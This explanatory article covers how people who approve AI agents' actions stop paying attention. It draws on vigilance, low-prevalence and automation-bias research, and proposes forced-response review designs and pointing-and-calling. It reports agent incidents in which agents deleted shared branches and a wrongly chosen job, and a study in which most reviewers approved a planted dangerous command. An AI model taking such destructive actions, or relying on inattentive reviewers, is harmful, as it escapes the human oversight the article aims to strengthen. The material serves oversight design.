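# Forced-response protocols for people who review AI agents' actions

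## Why do people who approve AI agents' actions stop paying attention?

A forced-response protocol prevents a reviewer from approving an AI agent's proposed action until they have given a substantive answer about it, for instance by writing down what could go wrong, or by recording what the right action would be before seeing the agent's proposal. Usually, the reviewer only has to click approve or reject. People who click approve many times an hour tend to stop reading what they approve. Psychologists measured the likely reasons in radar operators, baggage searchers and pilots long before AI agents existed.

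An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, to reach a goal someone has set. A chatbot can suggest a command that deletes old files, but an agent can run the command and delete them. Many agents therefore stop at certain points and show a permission prompt, which asks a person to allow one specific action. For a long time, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. This kind of review is passive approval, because the person only has to click approve or reject.

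The prompts exist because agents sometimes go wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases from the company's internal incident log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning disused lines of work in a code project, and the agent started deleting branches from the team's shared copy. In another, a user wanted to cancel a job on a computing cluster, and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Neither command would look alarming on a screen, and to catch the second, a reviewer would have had to ask whose job it was.

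The EU AI Act also relies on this kind of checking, since it requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, defines human oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, usually while the system runs, to reduce risk sufficiently. In the same volume, Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg argue that many supposedly new problems of overseeing AI are old problems of working with imperfect automation.

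### One dangerous command among many

The largest direct test of passive approval comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

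Of the 1,053 testers, 143 caught the command. That is 13.6 percent, and with a sample of this size chance alone would move the figure by only about two points either way. Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17 percent of the time. Among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts, the rate was about 5 percent. (An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.)

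Five in six testers approved a dangerous command even early in the session, so boredom cannot explain much of the problem with passive approval. Most of the problem is present near the start, perhaps because years of dismissing dialog boxes had made approval a habit. It then gets worse as the session goes on.

Some of the drop from 17 to 5 percent could reflect who was left in the later group, unless the experimenters assigned the position of the planted command at random, which the post does not specify. Each tester saw exactly one planted command, so the figures compare different people, not the same people over time. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also click faster than those who answered ten.

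There are other reasons to be cautious about the 13.6 percent figure, though none of them suggests it was made up. The hired testers worked in an artificial setting and not on their own code, and people with nothing to lose may well read less carefully than those whose own databases are at stake. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, and these commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous, unlike the ambiguous deletions in the incident log. It is hard to say whether, on balance, the testers were more or less likely than ordinary users to catch a dangerous command. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study to justify switching its customers from permission prompts to the automated check.

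Anthropic reports that people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use, up from the 93 percent in its earlier post. These figures are weak evidence of rubber-stamping by themselves, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97 percent of commands if that many were harmless and wanted. The planted command is better evidence, as is the finding that the same users reject an agent's overall plans far more often than its single actions. The way people configure the program adds some support. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point either run Claude Code in the mode that skips all prompts or told it to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the prompts switched off.

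### The vigilance decrement

In the Second World War, British airmen flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips as a watch went on. In 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

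In Mackworth's laboratory version of the task, subjects spent two hours watching a clock-like dial whose hand moved in regular single steps, and reported when it occasionally jumped a double step. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent within the first half hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the session. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals over time the vigilance decrement. Later experiments with many other tasks found the same pattern. Most or all of the loss occurred within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it within the first 15.

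*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review of 75 years of this research, reports that in Mackworth's experiments a half-hour break, an interrupting telephone call, or telling people how they were doing could reduce or remove the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. An employer who responds to careless approvals with a reminder to read every prompt is therefore repeating a remedy that failed in the original experiments.

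The National Academies chapter also reports that people detect signals less accurately, and their accuracy declines more steeply, when harmless background events come faster, even if the proportion of real signals stays the same. When an agent asks for permission every few seconds, its harmless requests create this kind of fast background.

Permission prompts only partly resemble Mackworth's test. His double step was over in a moment, and a subject who glanced away could not see it again, while a permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. A reviewer who approves a destructive command after looking at it for half a second had time to examine it, whereas a radar operator who missed a blip may never have had a fair chance to see it.

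### The low-prevalence effect

Reviewing is difficult partly because of time on task and partly because the thing people are looking for is rare. For *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. This tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare is called the low-prevalence effect.

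In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe described a later version with guns and knives. Observers missed about 20 percent of the weapons when half of the bags held one, and about 40 percent of the same weapons when 2 percent did.

Dangerous actions by an agent are probably rarer still. The closest large body of data comes from a baggage-screening game whose players looked for 78 kinds of forbidden item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time in 92 percent of cases, but they spotted the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time in only 27 percent of cases. Some of that gap may come from unfamiliarity, since players get little practice recognizing items that almost never appear. The same would hold for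 a programmer who has never seen an agent try to upload a password.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, helps explain why the rarity of bad cases matters even when a reviewer's eyesight and knowledge have not changed. The theory separates sensitivity from response bias, which a miss rate alone cannot distinguish. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell bad cases from good ones. Response bias is how ready the person is to call a case bad, whatever the evidence, and it depends on where they set the threshold, or criterion, for doing so.

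Suppose a reviewer reads each command and forms an impression of how suspicious it looks, which we can represent as a number. Harmless commands average 0 and dangerous ones average 2, but both kinds vary around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so some harmless commands look more suspicious than some dangerous ones. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, here 2. The reviewer rejects every command that scores above a threshold.

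Where should the threshold be? If the reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible and counts every mistake alike, the best place depends on p, the share of commands that are dangerous:

threshold = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

The first term is the midpoint between the two averages. The second moves the threshold up as dangerous commands become rarer, because a suspicious-looking command is then more and more likely to be a harmless one that happens to look odd. For a reviewer with a constant d′ of 2, the formula gives these results:

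| Share of commands that are dangerous | Best threshold | Dangerous commands missed | Harmless commands rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

The reviewer in the bottom row reads as well and knows as much as the one in the top row, but misses nine in ten dangerous commands. This is reasonable from the reviewer's point of view, because it produces fewer mistakes overall. Among 1,000 commands of which 10 are dangerous, a threshold of 1.0 would catch eight of the dangerous ones but needlessly reject about 157 safe ones. Raising the threshold to 3.3 misses nine dangerous commands but causes almost no needless rejections, so total mistakes fall from about 159 to fewer than 10.

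Mistakes should not all count equally. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless rejection, the best threshold for the bottom row goes back to exactly 1.0, and for a deleted production database, 99 times seems, if anything, too low. But a needless rejection immediately takes up the reviewer's time, whereas harm from a missed danger is rare and may fall on someone else, so a threshold that has drifted too high will feel right on nearly every working day.

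Real people move in the direction the formula predicts, but not as far. The rise from 20 to 40 percent in Wolfe's baggage study is much less steep than the one in the table. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' thresholds for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large shift for a psychological experiment. Sensitivity did not change reliably (the estimated difference was 0.13 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero). Professional searchers such as radiologists did not differ reliably from novices. The direction of the threshold shift hardly seems in doubt, but its size may be somewhat exaggerated, since small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which often means that weak results went unpublished.

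Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, almost all of this feedback is that no target was present, so people learn to expect none. In some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, the opposite happens, and they start to count milder and milder cases as bad. A person who approves an agent's commands is arguably sorting rather than searching, so the low-prevalence effect might not appear at all if reviewers learned nothing about the results. But reviewers usually do learn something, because they see that the command runs, nothing breaks, and the next prompt appears. This is close to feedback after every trial, the condition in which the shift was larger.

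### Not looking at all

The threshold explanation depends on the reviewer looking at each case and weighing it. Researchers have long disputed whether people do this. In vigilance experiments, some early researchers attributed the decline to a rising threshold and others to falling sensitivity. By 1963, the psychologists Jerison and Pickett had suggested that observers might have stopped attending for part of the time. *The vigilance decrement* explains that the dispute is hard to settle because a person who is daydreaming reports no signals and raises no false alarms. In signal detection statistics, that is difficult to distinguish from a higher threshold combined with lower sensitivity.

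Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tried to measure mind wandering directly. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls over 1,420 trials. The T appeared on half of the trials for some people and on a tenth for the others. After one in four trials, the experimenters asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or about something else. On trials with a T, people in the rare-target group reported more mind wandering, and people whose minds had wandered missed the T more often. Once the statistical model included mind wandering, adding the rarity of the target improved its predictions very little.

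Dewis and colleagues left open the possibility that rarity has an effect of its own, which seems wise given twenty years of earlier results. Their measure relies on people's reports of their own thoughts, and searching for a letter T is much simpler than judging a command. But if they are even half right, a good part of what looks like a cautious threshold is inattention.

A third possibility is that reviewers respond before they have taken in what they are looking at. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff found that people who seldom see a target start to answer faster, and that many of their misses are response errors that they correct if allowed to change their answer. Most users of permission prompts have probably clicked approve a moment before noticing what the command was, and by then an agent's command may have finished running.

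The tester study doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester has been working for some time, has seen dozens of harmless commands in a row and has a finger resting on the approve key. So a vigilance decrement, a raised threshold, a wandering mind or a hasty click would each produce the same fall from 17 to 5 percent. Separating sensitivity from bias would also require the rate at which these testers rejected harmless commands, which Anthropic doesn't report.

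### Automation bias

The radar operators and baggage searchers had to judge raw images for themselves. A permission prompt comes with a built-in recommendation, because the agent has already chosen an action and is requesting approval. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output without checking it enough. When the output is wrong, this bias results in overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that should have been refused.

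Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?* Students did a simulated flight task in which they had to respond to events on a set of gauges. Half of them also had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and was right most of the time. All of them knew that the gauges were fully reliable. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it on the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two thirds of the time. Skitka and colleagues called the first kind of mistake an error of omission and the second an error of commission, which is also the kind a reviewer makes by approving an agent's harmful command.

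In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that attention is central to both automation bias and complacency, which is the failure to monitor a system that usually works. Complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. This describes a programmer in the middle of a project fairly well, because the approval prompt interrupts the work they care about and approving is the quickest way back to it.

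Reviewers pay even less attention when an agent has a good track record. This is reasonable, because each command that turns out fine is evidence that the agent can be trusted with the next one, and a reviewer who spent five minutes on every prompt would waste most of that time. But the evidence is about ordinary commands, and the review exists to catch the exceptions. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions did not prevent it.

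## What is a forced-response protocol, and how is it meant to work?

A forced-response protocol requires reviewers to answer a question about an agent's action before they can approve it, since neither training nor instructions reliably get them to check. The correct answer has to depend on what the action is. A box marked "I have read this command" would not count, because a reviewer can tick it without knowing whether the command deletes a file or prints one.

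### From microwave ovens to AI interfaces

The idea comes from the design of physical machines. In *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988), Donald Norman describes forcing functions, which are constraints that stop a person from taking the next step until the previous one has succeeded. One kind is the interlock, which makes people perform steps in the right order. In a car with an automatic transmission, for instance, the driver must press the brake before shifting out of Park. A forced-response protocol is an interlock that requires a reviewer to give an answer before approving an agent's action.

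Norman's examples include the dead man's switch, which a train driver has to hold down to keep the train moving. Some drivers tied the switch down or put a weight on the pedal, so engineers looked for ways to tell whether the driver was awake. Some of the resulting devices require the driver to respond to queries. This is close to a forced response, but it tests only whether the driver is alert, not whether they have understood anything.

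Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, brought the idea into medicine with *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003). He argued that most diagnostic errors in emergency departments are errors of thinking, and that doctors can learn to interrupt them by monitoring their own reasoning. A doctor who has found one fracture on an X-ray might make it a rule to look for a second. In *Cognitive debiasing 2* (2013), Croskerry, Geeta Singhal and Sílvia Mamede ranked such measures by how forceful they are. One of the strongest is removing concentrated potassium from hospital wards, so that nobody there can give it by mistake. Cognitive forcing functions are much weaker, because they work only if the clinician remembers to stop and consider alternatives. Croskerry and his colleagues acknowledged that doctors had long taught many of these rules but researchers had rarely studied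 them.

Designers of AI interfaces kept the thinking step but returned to having the machine enforce it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes cognitive forcing functions as interrupting automatic acceptance by withholding information or by requiring users to commit to a judgment before they see the AI's recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran an influential early experiment with such designs in 2021.

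Wan and Bolton, in *A Taxonomy of Forcing Functions for Addressing Human Errors in Human-machine Interaction*, distinguish hard forcing functions, which the machine enforces, from soft ones such as training and warning signs, which only make an error less likely. A forced response is partly hard and partly soft. Software can keep the approve button locked until the box contains text, but it cannot make sure that the reviewer thought about the text, because there is no sensor for attention comparable to the one that detects whether a microwave oven's door is open.

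### An agent asks to delete old customers

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove inactive customers from its database, meaning those who have not ordered anything for five years. The agent writes a command that deletes every customer whose account was created more than five years ago. The two rules sound alike, but the agent's version would delete long-standing customers who still order, including some who ordered this morning. Deleting a customer from this database also deletes their invoices, which the company has to keep for ten years, and nobody has mentioned this.

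Under passive approval, the reviewer sees something like this:

```
The agent wants to run a command on: PRODUCTION DATABASE

DELETE FROM customers WHERE created_at < '2021-12-01'
Customers affected: 48,210

[ Approve ]   [ Reject ]
```

An attentive reviewer could catch the first mistake from this screen, since it shows the words "created_at". People often miss such errors, Norman explains, because they concentrate on the action rather than on what it acts on, and they have usually just decided that they want the action done. Confirmation boxes work fairly well against slips, such as pressing the wrong key, because the box comes as a surprise, but much less well against mistakes, where the person meant to do what they did and expected the box. Here, the reviewer wanted customers deleted and sees a request to delete customers. 48,210 looks fine to anyone who hasn't thought about what the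 number should be.

Some products let reviewers do more than approve or reject an action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the agent-building toolkit LangChain also lets them edit the action, and the coding agent Devin lets them comment when they review its plans. But reviewers can ignore these options, so the review is still passive approval.

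### What the reviewer might have to produce

The least demanding response is to restate the action. Some websites make users type a project's name before deleting it, and Japanese train drivers point at a signal and say its state aloud. A reviewer who has to describe the command in their own words will probably write "customers created before December 2021", and might notice the problem while typing "created". But a reviewer can restate a command accurately without asking whether it is the right one.

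Risk naming asks for something that is not on the screen:

```
The agent wants to run a command on: PRODUCTION DATABASE

DELETE FROM customers WHERE created_at < '2021-12-01'
Customers affected: 48,210

What could we lose that nobody asked to delete?
[                                                    ]

[ Approve: locked until you answer ]   [ Reject ]
```

This question is well suited to catching the second mistake. A reviewer who knows how the database works may think of the invoices, which neither the command nor the original request mentions. The question could also expose the wrong date rule, if the reviewer wonders which customers might be on the list by accident. But a reviewer could also type "data loss", which is true of every deletion and reveals neither mistake.

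With predict-first review, the command stays hidden at first:

```
The agent is ready to remove inactive customers from: PRODUCTION DATABASE

Which customers should it delete, and roughly how many?
[ No orders since December 2021. Maybe 6,000?         ]

[ Show the agent's command ]
```

After the reviewer answers, the next screen shows the prediction beside the command and its count of 48,210. The reviewer now has reason to be suspicious, because the command would delete eight times as many customers as expected. If the reviewer forgot about the invoices, though, the predicted deletion would have destroyed them too. The agent's command then matches the prediction on this point, which is likely to reassure the reviewer.

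Predicting the agent's next action is usually harder than naming a risk, because the reviewer has to work out part of the task. By the fortieth command in a long programming session, they may have no idea what the agent should do next. A command can also be written correctly in many ways, so it makes more sense to ask about its effect, such as which customers will be removed, than about its exact wording.

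A reviewer can also give a reason after deciding. The effort this takes depends on what counts as a reason. "Looks fine" takes a second, whereas "I checked that nobody on the list has ordered since 2021" takes work. In either case, the reviewer has already decided, and people tend to look for support for decisions they have made.

None of these responses deals well with harm that builds up over several actions. Suppose the agent had asked an hour earlier to switch off the nightly backups to save disk space, and the reviewer had agreed. Switching off backups for a day and deleting old customers may each be reasonable, but together they could make a bad deletion permanent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approving actions one at a time cannot reveal such combinations. It proposes approval screens that restate what the user wanted, tie the approval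 to the exact action, show the combined consequence and keep every claim checkable.

### Proposals for reviewing AI-written code

The most detailed proposals for programmers come from Stephanie Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. At an important checkpoint, a review tool might delay showing the agent's answer, or require the reviewer to give an independent answer first. It might ask which failure the reviewer expects before showing the test results. Before a high-risk change, it might ask for a reason tied to evidence, or for the invariant that the reviewer checked. (An invariant is a condition that must stay true, such as "no customer with a recent order disappears".)

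Jarmak also wants questions that fit the action. A reviewer can answer "Have you reviewed this?" by ticking a box. For a change to a program's access rules, she would instead ask which boundary changed and which refused request shows that it is still closed. The reviewer may still answer wrongly, but it is harder to answer without looking at the change.

A well-chosen question helps little if the reviewer has no practical way to answer it. Someone who doubts that 48,210 customers are inactive needs to see a few of them with the dates of their last orders. Jarmak therefore gives priority to making checks easy. For a change to a database's structure, she suggests rehearsing both the change and its reversal on representative data. If a company can make only one improvement to the deletion screen, a sample of ten customers from the list may well help reviewers more than a text box.

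### Choices in the design

Designers have to decide whether to ask the question before or after the reviewer sees the proposal. Reviewers have to make a prediction before they see it, but most risks are easier to name with the command in view. When Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on AI-generated plans for writing tasks, participants saw the AI's plan and draft, rated how ready both were to use, answered the forcing question, and then rated them again. This order lets researchers see who changed their mind. But it also means that people commit to a view of the AI's work before they answer the question, which could make the question less effective.

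In one version of the same experiment, participants picked a step of the plan and said what the AI had assumed in choosing it, either by selecting from a list or by typing their own answer. Selecting from a list is quick, and the options can alert newcomers to risks they would never have thought of. But a reviewer can pick an option without reading the command, and the list can only alert them to risks that its writer included. Ghosh and colleagues had an AI model write the assumptions and a false alternative for each step. In the database example, a model that wrote the command without accounting for the invoices might well leave them off the list of risks too.

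Ghosh and colleagues did not mark any answers as correct or incorrect, because they wanted reflection. Without scoring, however, the software has to accept "n/a" as readily as a careful paragraph. Predictions are fairly easy to score because the software can compare two numbers, such as 6,000 and 48,210, but a low score may only mean that the agent was wrong and the reviewer was right. A seeded error, which is a known bad case placed among the real ones, is a fairer test because the designers know what a good answer would contain.

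The last choice is whether to ask about every action or only some. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate in which fixed rules block dangerous actions and let low-risk ones through, so people review only the rest. The rules sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. This could help even before anyone types an answer, because dangerous actions make up a larger share of those that people review. Suppose that 10 commands in 1,000 are dangerous and the rules let 900 harmless ones through without review. The dangerous share of the remaining commands rises from 1 to 10 percent, and the idealized reviewer with a d′ of 2 who minimizes total mistakes misses 54 percent of the dangerous commands instead of 90 percent. However, nobody will review a dangerous command that the rules wrongly let through.

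Jarmak would aim the questions at moments when people are likely to accept without thinking. She draws on a 2023 study in which Barke and colleagues observed 20 programmers using AI suggestions. When the programmers already knew what they wanted, they checked suggestions only lightly, and when they were exploring, they compared and rejected more. Possible signs of the first state include a very quick approval or a long run of accepted actions from the same agent. Jarmak acknowledges that these signs are guesses, since an expert may also approve quickly, and the programmers were reviewing suggestions rather than the work of autonomous agents.

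Any of these designs also needs a way for reviewers to bypass it. Wan and Bolton warn that strict forcing functions prevent people from improvising when something unexpected happens. An engineer trying to stop a failing system may not have time to predict anything. Jarmak would allow a bypass but record who used it and why, what it covered, what evidence they had at the time, and what has to happen afterwards.

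### Why answering might help

The simplest explanation of how the protocol works is that a question directs the reviewer's attention to part of the screen. Nobody can restate a command without reading at least some of it, so the question should help with reviewers who approve without looking. It doesn't help a reviewer who reads "created_at" but doesn't know what it means. It may also draw attention away from other parts of the screen. For example, a reviewer estimating the number of customers could overlook that the agent is working on the live database rather than a test copy.

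Typing an answer also takes time, which should prevent some of the hasty clicks that Fleck and Mitroff found people could correct when given the chance. A ten-second lock on the button would do the same without requiring the reviewer to think about the action. To show that the question itself helps, an experiment needs a comparison group that waits just as long without answering anything.

Predict-first review is the only one of these responses designed to prevent anchoring, the tendency of a first answer to pull later judgments toward it. Once reviewers have seen the agent's date rule, they will struggle to think about the task as if they hadn't. But they may not stand by their own prediction after the reveal. Skitka's students often followed the computer even when it contradicted gauges they knew to be reliable. Similarly, a reviewer who sees 48,210 beside their own guess of 6,000 may conclude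 that they guessed badly.

Risk naming is meant to help reviewers recall what they already know. Many reviewers know that deleting customers also deletes their invoices, but don't think of it while clicking through prompts. A question about losses can remind them, though it can't teach the fact to someone who never learned it. Thinking about risks may also make every command seem more dangerous, and where rejecting requires no answer, it becomes the quicker choice. Reviewers would then reject more good commands along with the bad ones. In signal detection terms, their threshold for rejecting would be lower, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell good commands from bad, would be the same. A lower threshold could still be an improvement when the harm is rare and very serious, but it wouldn't mean that reviewers' judgment had improved, and anyone measuring the benefit needs to count the needless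 rejections too.

Finally, the answer leaves a record with the reviewer's name on it. People who expect to explain their approvals later have a stronger personal reason to read what they approve. This works only if someone might look at the record, and it may teach reviewers to protect themselves with sentences such as "approved based on the agent's explanation". Jarmak adds that the person responsible must be able to reject the work, narrow it or ask for more evidence, since otherwise they are accountable for something they don't control.

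## What does pointing and calling on Japanese railways show?

Pointing and calling is the Japanese practice of pointing at an object and saying its state aloud before acting. Train drivers do it with signals, speedometers and timetables, and many Japanese factories, building sites and hospitals have adopted it. It is an undemanding forced response because the worker only restates what is in front of them. Researchers have tested it since 1965, mostly in small laboratory experiments.

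### The gesture and its history

*ＫＹＴの手法*, a guide to hazard training from Japan's health and labour ministry (MHLW), describes a standard four-step form of pointing and calling. The worker looks at the object, then stretches out the right arm, points at it and names it. The worker then brings the hand to the ear and pauses to consider whether everything is in order. If it is, the worker swings the hand down toward the object and calls "Yoshi!", meaning roughly "good". A worker who has to operate the object does so only after finishing the gesture.

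Workers usually call out something specific. IEEE EMBS, an engineering society, gives the example of a driver who approaches a speed restriction, points at the sign and says "Limit 65 Distance 500". When leaving a station, the driver points at the timetable and reads out the departure time to the second. It is hard to say the right number without reading it, although a driver who has passed the same sign many times could probably say it from memory.

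The practice began as calling without pointing. In the story told in Flight Safety Australia's *Point it, call it, get it right*, a steam train driver who was losing his eyesight called out each signal to his fireman, who called it back. A railway manual included the practice by 1913. Nishiue, in *Pointing and Calling*, dates the addition of pointing to the late 1920s and says Japanese National Railways first required its staff to point when calling signals in 1970. The fireman could notice if the driver misread a signal, but a driver who works alone today has no second person to do so.

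No mechanism on the train enforces the gesture the way a locked approve button enforces a reviewer's response. In Wan and Bolton's terms, the gesture is a soft forcing function, and it depends on rules, training and supervision. Supervisors can check for it because an outstretched arm is visible from across a platform, but they can't see whether a driver who glanced at a signal took it in.

### Where the 85 percent figure comes from

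Articles about pointing and calling often claim that it reduces mistakes by almost 85 percent. Flight Safety Australia and IEEE EMBS credit this figure to a 1994 experiment by the Railway Technical Research Institute, the research body for Japan's railways, as does MHLW, which prints the same error rates. Kyoto University Hospital's *確認不足によるエラーに対するアンケート結果* (2016), a safety bulletin for the hospital's staff, instead attributes the rates to the psychologist Shigeru Haga and describes the task, in which people pressed the button that matched the display on a screen, 100 times in each of four conditions. Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto (1996) reported the experiment in a psychology journal, under the title *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of “finger-pointing and call”*.

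Neither MHLW nor the hospital gives the number of participants, but the percentages offer a clue. Eight people pressing 100 times each would make 800 presses per condition, and whole numbers of errors in 800 presses reproduce all four rates:

| Before pressing, the person | Errors per 100 presses | Errors, if eight people took part |
|---|---|---|
| did nothing | 2.38 | 19 |
| called only | 1.0 | 8 |
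| pointed only | 0.75 | 6 |
| pointed and called | 0.38 | 3 |

Sixteen or 24 people would fit equally well, with two or three times as many errors, and below 50 participants only multiples of eight fit. So the best-known number in this field may come from as few as 36 wrong button presses. A drop from 19 errors to 3 is still too large to put down to luck, if the presses were roughly independent. But the apparent advantage of pointing over calling might be luck, since it could be a difference of two errors.

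Errors fell to 42 percent of the baseline rate with calling alone and to 32 percent with pointing alone. If the two worked independently, doing both would leave about 13 percent, or 0.32 errors per 100 presses, close to the 0.38 that Haga and his colleagues measured. This fits the idea that pointing and calling help in different ways, though a couple of extra errors in any condition would change the comparison.

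Shinohara, Naito and colleagues (2013) report in *The effects of “finger pointing and calling” on cognitive control processes* that Kiyomiya and colleagues ran the first experimental study of pointing and calling in 1965. Participants responded to one of five visual signals, shown in random order, after pointing, calling, doing both or doing neither. Those who did both made significantly fewer errors. Haga's team based their first experiment on this design, then ran a second in which a misleading signal could prompt the wrong response. Pointing and calling reduced those errors too.

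The effect therefore seems likely to be real for tasks of this kind. But the 85 percent comes from people pressing buttons in a laboratory, with the correct answer on the screen in front of them, and there is no reason to expect the same percentage on a railway. Even so, Japanese railways still use the 1996 result to train staff, according to *The effect of independent double check on prevention of human error* (Masuda, Nakamura and colleagues, 2018).

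### Does pointing make people look?

The simplest explanation is that people look more reliably at what they point at. Haga tested this in *Effect of finger pointing on eye movement* with 20 students wearing eye trackers. A triangle or a square appeared for 0.75 seconds in one of six boxes to the left or right of a screen's center. A second shape then appeared in the middle, and the students clicked if the two matched. Half of the students had to point at every shape and the other half had to keep still, and nobody in either group spoke.

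Students who pointed moved their eyes all the way to the first shape in 95.7 percent of trials, compared with 75.2 percent for the others. Their gaze stayed there for 0.45 seconds instead of 0.37. They were no more accurate, at 97 percent compared with 98 percent for the others, but Haga had deliberately made the task easy enough to do with peripheral vision.

On the sixtieth and last trial, without warning the students, he made the first shape a triangle with a gap at one corner. Afterward he asked whether they had noticed the gap. He expected pointing to help, but only three of the ten who pointed had noticed, compared with two of the ten who kept still. With groups this small, a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected. Even so, seven of the ten students who pointed at the triangle missed the gap. They were checking whether the shape was a triangle, and a triangle with a gap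 still counted as one.

People also confuse similar-looking items. Mitobe and Higuchi (2016), in *Does finger pointing toward drug names prevent confusion between similar names*, showed 16 people four drug names at a time and asked them to decide quickly whether a particular drug was there. Pointing made people look at each name longer and more often. It reduced errors when exactly one similar name was present, but not reliably otherwise. Mitobe and Higuchi suggest that the benefit appears only when people are already making a fair number of errors.

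### Does calling help people remember?

Workers in Japanese industrial plants also point and call when they read an instruction they are about to carry out, so it matters whether doing so helps them remember the instruction. In *指差呼称が記憶成績に及ぼす効果* ("The effect of pointing and calling on memory performance"), Takahashi and Haga gave 16 students four seconds to memorize an instruction such as "1A motor, 1954 revolutions per minute". After a distracting task lasting one or 30 seconds, the students had to find the right machine in a grid of 16 and type in its setting. The machines differed only in their model numbers.

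Students who pointed at the instruction and read it aloud made fewer errors overall, but only because they made fewer mistakes with the setting. They chose the wrong machine about as often as when they had read the instruction silently. An agent in Anthropic's incident log similarly chose the wrong target when it tried to delete the computing job whose name was most similar to the intended one. Some students' comments also suggested that pointing and calling had hindered them.

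Researchers at the railway institute found a similar limit. They had developed five experiments, one for each supposed benefit of pointing and calling, as part of a computer program that would let railway workers experience the effect. Workers tend to doubt that the practice does anything, because the checks are easy and they rarely catch themselves in a mistake. The transport ministry (MLIT) described early results in its safety newsletter, *メルマガ「運輸安全」* (2010), and Shigemori, Sato and colleagues (2013) later published the work in *Human error prevention effect of point and call check*. Because the program is meant to persuade workers, its designers had reason to choose tasks that make the benefit easy to see, which makes the results that went against the practice more believable.

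In the memory experiment, 48 people watched a series of colored circles and pressed the matching button for each. After about 11 circles, they had to say whether the last one was the same color as an earlier one. Naming the colors aloud helped when the earlier circle was the one immediately before, but made people worse when it was three places back. MLIT concludes that calling suits simple checks, and that people facing complex, unfamiliar demands do better working in their own way.

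Calling can also help people recall which rule applies. Shinohara and colleagues had 20 people make a two-way choice about a pair of digits, using whichever of three rules a cue had just shown. When the rule could change from one trial to the next, people answered faster if they had pointed at the cue and called it out. They were no more accurate, but they made only 199 errors in almost 8,000 responses, which left little room for improvement. They rated the work as no more demanding. Pointing and calling also affected how long people spent preparing, so they may have answered faster because they had done some of the thinking earlier.

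### Would a pause do just as well?

Another possible explanation Haga lists is that the gesture prevents hasty responses by adding a delay between seeing and acting. Response times in the 1996 experiment gave this some support.

One of the institute's tasks tests hasty responses directly. A signal appeared every second, and 118 people had to press a button for each black circle but hold back for the occasional white one. They pressed wrongly less often when they called out each signal. Of all the experiments on pointing and calling, this one looks most like a session of permission prompts, since the person repeatedly says yes and must occasionally stop. However, a command that deletes the wrong customers is harder to recognize than a white circle, which anybody who looks will notice.

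In another task, the institute roughly compared pointing with a wait of the same length. It showed 25 people two numbers printed in different sizes, such as a small 19 beside a large 18, and asked which had the greater value or which was physically larger. Pointing reduced errors, but the error rate was about the same when people instead directed their attention to the task for one second before answering.

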